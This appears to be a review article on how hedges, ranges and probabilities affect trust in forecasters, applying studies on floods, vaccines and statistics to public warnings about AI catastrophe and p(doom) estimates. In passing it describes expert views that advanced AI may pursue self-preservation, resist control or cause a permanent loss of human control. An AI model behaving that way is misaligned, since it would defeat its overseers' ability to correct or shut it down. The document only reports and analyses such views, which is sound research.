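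A second experiment, with 243 people, used a flood and a forest fire and added a range, "10–30% likelihood". The range and the single percentage lost about the same amount of credibility, and both lost less than "unlikely". In a third experiment, with 246 people, a narrower range of 15% to 25% made no detectable difference either. Jenkins and colleagues cite an earlier study with a different result, by Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), on forecasts of a terrorist attack. After the attack happened, people found forecasters more credible and blamed them less if they had given a range rather than a single percentage.

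The wording changed people's opinion of the expert. On average, though, it made no detectable difference to whether they said they would evacuate a city the next time they heard the same forecast, or to how much they said they would pay for home insurance.

### Words that point towards or away from an event

Jenkins and colleagues' main explanation is that words for probability draw attention to different outcomes. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, while "a chance" draws attention to it happening. Percentages usually draw attention to the event happening too, even when they are low. On this view, people judge a forecaster partly by whether the wording drew attention to what happened. If a flood occurs, a forecaster who said there was "a small chance" of one can seem to have warned people, while one who said it was "unlikely" can seem to have ruled it out.

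Jenkins (2018) calls this the "directionality-outcome congruency" account. In support, Jenkins and colleagues cite Teigen and Brun (2003), who found that when an event happened, people were more surprised and rated a prediction as more wrong if its wording had pointed away from the event. *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (Jenkins and Harris, 2020) examines the same question for events with a 10% chance that happen and events with a 90% chance that don't.

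The explanation also fits an earlier finding by Jenkins and colleagues that the format made no difference when a "likely" event failed to happen. "Likely" and a high percentage both suggest that the event will happen, so neither should have an advantage when it doesn't.

People may also take "unlikely" to mean nearly impossible. In other experiments, participants saw a chart of possible outcomes and completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km." They tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart. Someone who understands the word this way will be more surprised when the event happens. Jenkins and colleagues mention another possibility, that numbers make people think more analytically.

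Forecasters could exploit the effect of direction by replacing "unlikely" with "a small chance". This may protect their reputation without making their forecasts more accurate or giving the audience more information about the size of the risk. A percentage seems to give similar protection, and it also makes the forecast easier to check once there are enough outcomes.

### What one outcome can show about a forecast

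Events correctly given a 20% chance still happen about one time in five. When one does, people who took "20%" to mean that it wouldn't happen will think the forecaster was wrong. A public body that publishes many honest forecasts can hardly avoid this. If it correctly gives ten unrelated events a 20% chance each, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

A single outcome says little about the quality of a forecast. In an invented example, a resident thinks a geologist is equally likely to be competent or careless. When a competent geologist gives a 20% chance, the event happens 20% of the time. When a careless one says the same, it happens 40% of the time. If the event happens, Bayes' rule gives:

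chance that she is competent = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 33%

The table compares this with what the resident should conclude if the geologist said "unlikely" and he took it to mean 2%.

| What the resident understood | Chance that she is competent if the event happens | Chance that she is competent if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 57% |
| 2% | 5% | 62% |

Some loss of credibility is therefore reasonable even after a correct forecast. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that people who call such a forecast wrong misunderstand uncertainty, but a person who only trusts the forecaster a little less may be reasoning well. How far trust should fall depends on what the person knew beforehand. If the resident had been 95% sure that the geologist was competent, one flood should lower that confidence only to about 90%.

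The table also suggests why "unlikely" could damage trust so much. A resident who took it to mean a 2% chance would be right to lose almost all trust in the geologist after the flood, so his mistake is in how he understood the word.

Telling a competent geologist from a careless one requires the outcomes of many forecasts. By a rough calculation, someone would need about 35 separate forecasts of a 20% chance to have an 80% chance of detecting the careless one while wrongly accusing a competent one no more than 5% of the time. A weather service can make that many forecasts in a season, but a volcanologist may not make that many in a career.

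### When early doubt protects trust

There is fairly good evidence that admitting uncertainty limits the immediate loss of trust when a factual claim turns out to be wrong. Both vaccine experiments that measured trust in the source found this. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, an experiment on artificial teammates, people also lost less trust after bad advice if the advice had come with a measure of uncertainty. For probability forecasts, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that a number protects credibility better than the word "unlikely".

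Admitting uncertainty makes most sense when a claim has a substantial chance of changing and expressing doubt has little initial downside. If the claim holds up, there was no loss of trust for the admission to prevent, and it may have made people less willing to follow good advice. The vaccine experiments can't show how large this downside is, because the claim always turned out to be wrong or too optimistic.

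They also can't show whether audiences distinguish honest doubt from a routine disclaimer. A careless agency could add "this may change" to everything it publishes and keep some trust it doesn't deserve. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on how repeated statements of uncertainty affect trust. Dries told Undark that the aim should be trustworthiness rather than simply maintaining trust.

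Non-experimental evidence is weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general. Of those whose scepticism had grown, about 61% felt that key information was missing, including information about uncertainties. But they were explaining their attitudes afterwards, and many complained that the communication was incomprehensible, so the survey can't show that admitting uncertainty would have kept their trust.

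Time is probably the biggest difference between the vaccine experiments and real life. Participants read the caveat and the correction in the same session, even when the story put a week or several months between them. In reality, people may remember an announcement but forget its caveat, or may have seen only a headline that left it out. Batteux and colleagues point out that forgetting could also help the authority, because people who have forgotten the original claim won't notice that the new evidence contradicts it.

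## Studies of how audiences receive AI risk claims

Warnings that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe take most of the forms tested in the earlier experiments, including hedges, probabilities and unqualified assertions. Researchers have only begun to study how the public reacts to these warnings. They have mostly asked whether people become more convinced, more worried or more willing to act, and seldom whether people trust the speaker.

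### Numbers and words for AI risk

Many AI researchers sum up their view as a single probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, informally called p(doom). Published figures range from near 0 to near 100 percent.

| Whose figure | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe caused by AI |
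| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | About 3% | Extinction or near-extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Evan Hubinger, a research leader at the AI company Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10% to 20% | Human extinction caused by AI |
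| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI |

The two extremes come from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), and the Metaculus figure comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports the figures from Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* urges caution in comparing such numbers, because people define "doom" differently and assume different deadlines and conditions.

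Journalists can accurately report very different figures from the same survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the 2023 question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high figures. Some researchers also object to the question. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

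Other warnings contain no number. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Hubinger hedged, writing that AI "could kill all humans". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made their claim without a hedge in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The experiments on unemployment figures usually kept the estimate the same and changed only the uncertainty around it. Public claims about AI risk are harder to compare this way. An expert who says 99% is both more certain of the outcome and more alarming than one who says 10%, so a listener who trusts one of them less could be reacting to either difference. The listener also can't tell from "10%" alone how firmly the expert holds that estimate. One expert might accept anything from 8% to 12%, and another anything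 from 1% to 50%.

### What "10%" means to different listeners

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Hubinger publicly backed him and put his own p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, at over 10%. According to Axios, people inside a laboratory can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

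If this is right, insiders mainly hear the doubt, while outsiders mainly hear the size of the risk. Outsiders who think of aircraft may also assume that engineers have measured the risk. But Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts often give their best guess because there is little empirical evidence on AI catastrophes. Outsiders may read more precision into "10%" than the expert intended. This is a journalist's interpretation, though, and nobody seems to have asked listeners what they take the number to mean.

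Listeners also argued about the motives behind Hubinger's post. Many called it either a communications blunder or "fear marketing", since it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. A warning about one's own product should be unusually credible because it seems to go against the seller's interest. It loses that advantage if people think a frightening product also sounds powerful, and so worth investing in.

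### Experts as an audience

Field wanted to know why experts disagree so much. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and about 10% responded. His final sample was 111 graduate students and published authors. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

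The experts' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that humans can always switch off, and the other saw future AI as an agent that may resist control. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Overall, 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever their main goal, or had only heard the name. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from this unfamiliarity. But the correlation between knowing the term and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, and it could arise partly because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

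Field also gave each expert one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings: an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed the experts' views, but only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

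The experts rated how plausible and convincing each text was, and they rated Russell's highest. These ratings come close to measuring trust in the claims, but Field didn't ask whether the experts trusted the writers. The survey also doesn't show how the public reacts to disagreement among AI experts, which has lowered experts' credibility in some other sciences.

### An appeal to experts that backfired

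*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how AI Impacts, a research group, informally tested arguments for AI risk on the American public. The group ran four polls with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants gave their p(doom), read one of eleven arguments, rated it, and gave their p(doom) again.

In the main poll, 65% of people didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3%. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the three worst at raising p(doom) but among the three that people found most "compelling", so these ratings may not be a good measure of an argument's quality.

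The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising p(doom). AI Impacts found this interesting because people who worry about AI constantly appeal to experts in public. A reader's comment on the post suggests that the experts' figure was too low to raise participants' estimates, which seems a better explanation than public distrust of AI experts. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but their own initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

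Someone who trusts the experts should lower her estimate if theirs is lower than hers. If she starts at 24%, reads "5%" and moves to 20%, her weight of advice is (20 − 24) / (5 − 24), or about 0.21. She has moved about a fifth of the way toward the experts' estimate, but a test of whether arguments raise p(doom) would count her response as a failure.

The ranking could also be due to chance. Only about 45 people read each argument. If an argument changed answers at the overall rates, about nine of its readers would raise their answer and seven would lower it. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis.

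People's answers also depended on details that had little to do with the risk. They gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from buttons, perhaps because two of the buttons were for figures below 5%. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their p(doom) while 7 raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, people's estimates moved upwards overall.

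### Before and after a talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Roughly 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match survey answers from before and after the event for 89 of them.

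The survey asked people to choose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose by only 6.4 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, though the median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

The shift depended on how much people already knew about the topic. The table excludes the one person who had never heard of it.

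| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among self-described experts comes from just two people, so it is very weak evidence.

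People also became more confident in their own answers. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among newcomers. The event can't show whether the speaker's certainty caused these increases, because an hour on any topic might make people feel they understand it better, and no second audience heard a more hedged version of the talk.

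The audience moved towards Soares's view but stayed far from his near-certainty. If his claim counts as 97.5%, the midpoint of the top band, the average listener moved about 14% of the way there. People in typical advice experiments move at least twice as far. The comparison is rough because nearly half of this audience already knew a great deal about the arguments, and their first answers will have reflected that knowledge.

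Everyone surveyed had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker, Soares, was one of the study's two authors. There was no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree. The survey measured persuasion, the listeners' own confidence and how much priority they thought the risk deserved, but not whether they found Soares competent or honest. The results therefore don't show whether people he persuaded thought he was reckless, or whether people who thought he was wrong still found him honest.

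### Headlines and forecasts

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that measured concern about AI among 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce worry about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which stayed higher than worry about extinction.

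Hoes and Gilardi measured how the headlines affected beliefs about AI, but they didn't measure credibility. The headlines could have made people more worried while also making them think the experts or the newspaper were exaggerating.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults either no forecast or a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the forecasts increased concern about unemployment, but an earlier date generally had no more effect than a later one, and none of the forecasts changed support for policies such as a universal basic income. The difference between a 5% and a 20% p(doom) may likewise matter less to the public than to experts, but this is speculation because dates and probabilities are different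 kinds of number.

### Willingness to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would move people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

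Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. However, existential risk ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's description of it as the weakest theme across all demographics is too strong.

Participants chose between messages, so the test only ranks them and can't show whether the extinction messages would move many people or hardly anyone. The scores also depend on a few wordings. One unpopular message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations on AI. They also work for organisations that campaign on such issues, and wanted to find an effective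 message.

People can believe a message that works poorly in a campaign. In a September 2026 poll of 2,064 Americans, 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The poll took place days after Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings, so opinion may have shifted since the message test. But people can also believe that AI might kill everyone and still be more willing to sign a petition about jobs.

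### Trust in AI scientists as a group

Surveys have measured only general trust in the people who make these claims. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes surveys that the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center ran between 2023 and 2025. Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists overall, mainly because they were concerned that AI research has dangerous unintended consequences.

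An expert who convinces people that AI is dangerous may also strengthen the concern that makes them distrust AI scientists. Listeners might make an exception for the expert who warned them, or they might ask why she works on the technology at all. The surveys didn't test how people react to particular statements, so they don't show which response is more likely.

### The missing experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied an AI expert's stated probability, range or confidence and measured how credible people found the expert. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, since participants could read the same short interview with an AI researcher, with only the sentence giving the estimate changed between groups.

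| | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | "There is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century." | "There is a 90% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century." |
| Figure with a range | "There is a 10% chance (range 5% to 15%) that AI will cause human extinction this century." | "There is a 90% chance (range 85% to 95%) that AI will cause human extinction this century." |
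| Unsure expert | "I am not sure, but I think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century." | "I am not sure, but I think there is a 90% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century." |

Differences within a column would show the effect of the expert's doubt, and differences within a row would show the effect of the size of the risk. A seventh group could read only a hedged claim, "AI could cause human extinction this century."

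All participants would rate the claim's reliability and, separately, the expert's competence, honesty and goodwill. They would also say how certain the expert seemed and whether they took the figure to be a measurement or a best guess, which would test the account of how outsiders interpret "10%". To test whether people suspect that AI companies use fear as marketing, a second experiment could tell some participants that the expert works for an AI company and others that the expert works for a university.

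Asking participants for their own probability before and after the interview would show whether they followed the expert, as well as how they rated her. But the weight of advice would work poorly in the 10% versions because many participants would start too close to 10% (the median first answer in AI Impacts' poll was 11%). For them, the change in their estimate would be more useful.

The groups would need to be large, because the effects of uncertainty on trust are usually small. A study needs about 1,570 people per group, or about 11,000 for all seven groups, to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations 80% of the time. Hoes and Gilardi recruited almost that many people in total for their three experiments on headlines.

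## Applying the findings to AI risk claims that cannot yet be checked

Without a direct experiment on AI warnings, predictions about how hedging affects trust must rely on experiments on other subjects. The less those experiments resemble AI warnings, the less reliable the predictions are.

### Six conditions compared

The table pairs six features of AI risk claims with the closest experimental finding and the reaction it predicts.

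| Feature of AI risk claims | Closest finding | Predicted reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check the outcome yet | Without feedback, people followed a confident adviser more closely than a cautious one | Speakers who sound sure gain influence |
| Listeners and experts may share mistakes | Without feedback, people favoured advisers who agreed with them | Each camp trusts its own experts |
| The claim is a probability that nobody has measured | A range slightly lowered trust in a statistic but barely changed trust in its source | A range costs the speaker little |
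| Experts disagree in public | Disagreement made science seem less certain, and in one experiment made the source less credible | Warnings seem less settled, and AI experts may lose some credibility |
| Many listeners already have an opinion | A caveat lowered trust among readers who shared a conclusion and raised it among readers who didn't | Hedged warnings lose some trust among worried people and gain some among sceptics |
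| Speakers have something to gain or lose | A doctor who admitted his study's limits seemed less biased than one who boasted | Warnings against the speaker's own interests gain credibility |

The closest match between AI risk claims and the photograph experiments by Sah, Moore and MacCoun is the lack of feedback. Participants who never learned the true weights were in much the same position as people who hear a forecast for 2100. But they had only one adviser, and they knew he had seen a better picture. People who follow the AI debate hear many experts who contradict each other, none of whom has observed the outcome. An expert's confidence should therefore affect their trust less than it did in the laboratory.

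Pescetelli and Yeung's finding about agreement applies well to people who follow the debate closely. They may have learned the arguments for or against AI risk from the same few essays as the experts they agree with. The finding is less useful for people who have never thought about the question, because they have no answer of their own to compare with the expert's.

The findings on expert disagreement also apply to AI risk, where the effect may be stronger. *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan for the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions, worked in teams for cash prizes. The organisers expected them to converge on shared estimates of the risks to humanity, but in most categories they didn't. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues then had 22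 people who disagreed about AI work together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 150 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%. Few of the disputes in the trust experiments were nearly as wide.

The disagreement also partly follows people's jobs. Respondents to Field's survey rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that catastrophic AI risks are overstated. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry professionals 3.57. The safety researchers were a very small group, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Listeners who notice such a pattern may still conclude that experts believe whatever suits their work.

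The experiments on listeners who already have an opinion are only a moderate match for AI risk claims. They used findings with two sides, such as whether hurricanes have become more frequent, but a p(doom) of 10% has no clear side. It is a warning to someone who thinks the risk is zero but good news to someone who puts it at 50%.

Findings about speakers' interests apply only weakly to AI risk claims, because listeners can find a motive for almost any position. An employee of an AI company may be advertising its product, a campaigner needs donations, and a sceptic may work for a company that wants to avoid regulation. A resignation is more informative than a statement because the speaker gives up a job.

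### What ten years without a catastrophe would show

Suppose one expert gives a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe between 2026 and 2100, and another gives 90%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the risk is the same in each of those 74 years. If *p* is an expert's figure for the whole period, then:

chance of ten years without a catastrophe = (1 − *p*)^(10/74)

The probability of ten safe years is 0.95^(10/74), or about 99.31%, under the 5% expert's estimate and 0.10^(10/74), or about 73.26%, under the 90% expert's. Both experts would expect ten safe years, so seeing them favours the lower estimate by only 99.31 / 73.26, or about 1.36 to 1. A listener who initially thought that one of the two experts was right, and that each was equally likely to be, should now give the 5% expert about a 58% chance of being right.

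The next table compares other figures with 5% in the same way.

| Figure compared with 5% | Evidence for 5% after ten safe years | Evidence for 5% if there is no catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
| 25% | 1.03 to 1 | 1.27 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.36 to 1 | 9.5 to 1 |
| 99% | 1.85 to 1 | 95 to 1 |

The outcome will not settle whether an expert who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5% is more accurate than one who says 10%. Even if no catastrophe occurs by then, that would favour the 5% estimate by only 1.06 to 1.

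These results depend heavily on assuming constant risk. If the second expert had meant 90% within ten years, ten safe years would favour the 5% expert by about 10 to 1. If both experts thought nobody could build a dangerous system before 2040, safe years before then would not help a listener choose between them.

An extinction forecast also can't be confirmed to an audience, as a flood forecast can, because nobody would be left to see it come true. Listeners can only observe years in which the catastrophe hasn't happened, so a speaker who gives a high probability slowly loses their trust, even if the figure is right. After a catastrophe that left survivors, such as a permanent loss of control over AI systems, people could at least see that a warning had been correct.

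Many warnings are also conditional. According to Axios, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without better ways of aligning it with human aims. If nobody builds superintelligence, or if better methods come first, his claim goes untested. People who act on a warning can also prevent the event that would have proved it right, and sceptics may then call the warning exaggerated.

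### Two readings of the evidence

One reading of the experiments is that reckless speakers will gain influence by sounding confident, and careful ones will feel pressure to imitate them. A speaker whose forecast runs to 2100 won't be proved wrong in front of today's audience, so sounding sure won't damage their credibility later. In the photograph task, participants without feedback followed confident advisers closely even when those advisers were always wrong. Posts that sound certain are also shared slightly more often.

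The other reading is that audiences accept uncertainty without losing much trust in the speaker. In the pooled results of 28 experiments, stating uncertainty made no difference on average to trust in the source. Sports fans were slightly more likely to follow a forecast that came with a range. This reading holds up even though AI risk claims can't yet be checked, because participants in most of these experiments never found out whether the claim was right either.

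Much of the conflict arises because the experimenters varied different things. The cautious adviser in the photograph task was only 30% sure of his answer, which is close to admitting he was probably wrong, whereas the statisticians who published a range still stood by their central estimate. The outcomes also differed. Without feedback, the cautious adviser's influence fell much more than his credibility ratings.

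A researcher who says "my best guess is 10%, and I could defend anything from 3% to 30%" will probably keep most listeners' trust, while one who says "I really have no idea" may keep their goodwill but lose their attention. These predictions are guesses, but they fit both sets of results.

Very high and very low estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are both confident claims. An estimate of 99% and an estimate of 0.1% both express near certainty about whether a catastrophe will happen, while 50% expresses the least confidence. If audiences trust confident speakers more when nobody can check the claims, this should help speakers at both extremes at the expense of those in the middle, rather than favoring alarming speakers in particular.

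### Why a p(doom) figure is not an error range

Statisticians calculate the range around an unemployment figure from the size and design of a survey, and another office with the same data would get roughly the same range. A p(doom) is a personal judgment, so two careful people can read the same evidence and reach very different figures. One person's figure can also depend on how someone asks for it. The organisers of the 2022 tournament tested this on members of the public. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5%. When asked for odds, and given examples of very unlikely events, the median respondent said about 1 in 30 million, which is more than a million times lower.

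A range around a p(doom) also differs from a range around an unemployment figure. The unemployment range shows where the true number of unemployed people probably lies, but nobody will ever be able to count the true probability of an AI catastrophe. An expert who says "10%, with a range from 1% to 50%" mostly means that good new evidence could move the estimate a long way. For a single bet on the outcome, only the 10% matters. Few listeners will know this, and the experiments on official statistics can't show how they would interpret such a range.

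The findings are harder to apply when experts give conflicting figures. A listener may hear "5% to 15%" from one expert, "effectively zero" from another and "99%" from a third. The first expert's range then looks far too narrow as a summary of expert opinion, even if it honestly describes that expert's own view. Listeners face technical uncertainty and consensus uncertainty together, but the usual finding that ranges do little harm to trust comes from cases with only one source.

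Even a low probability of catastrophe can alarm people, while a margin of error around an unemployment figure seldom does. Adding a range to a p(doom) may increase the alarm, because "up to 50%" is easier to remember than "as low as 1%". Depending on which end people notice, the range might raise trust, as the best and worst cases did in the sea-level experiment by Howe and colleagues, or lower it, as the storm-surge warning did in the same experiment.

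### Forecasts that have already come due

Some forecasts about AI can already be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

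| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so more. Each row favours the specialists by between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, which is stronger evidence than ten safe years would give for a 5% forecast over a 90% one. Unexpectedly fast progress in general explains all four rows, so multiplying their ratios to get about 65 to 1 greatly exaggerates the evidence.

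Specialists may also have done well on AI partly because they tend to expect rapid progress in their own field. That tendency made them too optimistic about climate technology. Specialists expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Later forecasts by experts have also been too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel how well AI would do in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14%, according to the institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader noted in a comment on the post that the set had only 15 problems and the model had solved five,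 so the gap amounts to only a few problems.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a similar result for a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before AI fails more than 20% of the time. In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May, the median expert forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

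These panels include many people with no particular fear of AI. The 421 volunteers in a survey on the website AI Digest were more worried. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. Their median forecast for a difficult mathematics test was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies ($16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion actual).

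Some of the volunteers also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, which allows a direct check of calibration. By a rough calculation from the published counts, about 77% of the ranges contained the answer. This is very close to 80%, but the share varied widely between questions, from 87% for a programming test to 58% for revenue. With only seven questions, the overall figure could have been quite different in another year.

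The survey questions closest to catastrophe concerned OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities are. The median volunteer gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both did. The volunteers gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it also rose. These ratings are still the company's judgments about what a model could do, and they don't measure actual harm.

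The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the most ambitious record. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same group, found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. For example, the best score on a programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast. In a later update, the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. It also counted some misses, including a predicted Chinese government push to merge the country's AI projects, which doesn't seem to have happened.

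### Is accuracy about AI progress evidence about catastrophe?

The direct evidence so far suggests that people's accuracy on questions that can be checked is not much help in judging their claims about risks that can't be. In the tournament data, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. In a related comparison, Epoch AI found that volunteers who expected AI to outperform people at everything by 2030 did about as well on the technical questions as those who expected it later.

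These null results are limited because most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, and individual forecasters did no better on them than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. A catastrophe would break the trend, so skill at predicting ordinary years may be the wrong skill to measure.

An invented example shows a deeper reason. Anna thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will surpass human experts by 2040, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does. Ben puts these at 50% and 1%. If neither sees any danger from weaker AI, their figures for catastrophe are:

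- Anna: 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%
- Ben: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5%

Suppose AI then surpasses human experts in 2030. Anna made the better forecast, but the event raises her figure to 50% and Ben's to 1%, so the gap between them grows from 44.5 to 49 percentage points. The event has tested their views on progress but not on control, which is where they disagree.

Rosenberg and colleagues brought together people who were concerned about AI risk and people who were sceptical of it to look for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds the most. When the researchers paired concerned participants with sceptical ones, their estimates differed by 22.7 percentage points on average. The participants expected the best question, whether an AI evaluator would find highly dangerous abilities in a model before 2030, to narrow that gap by only 1.2 points.

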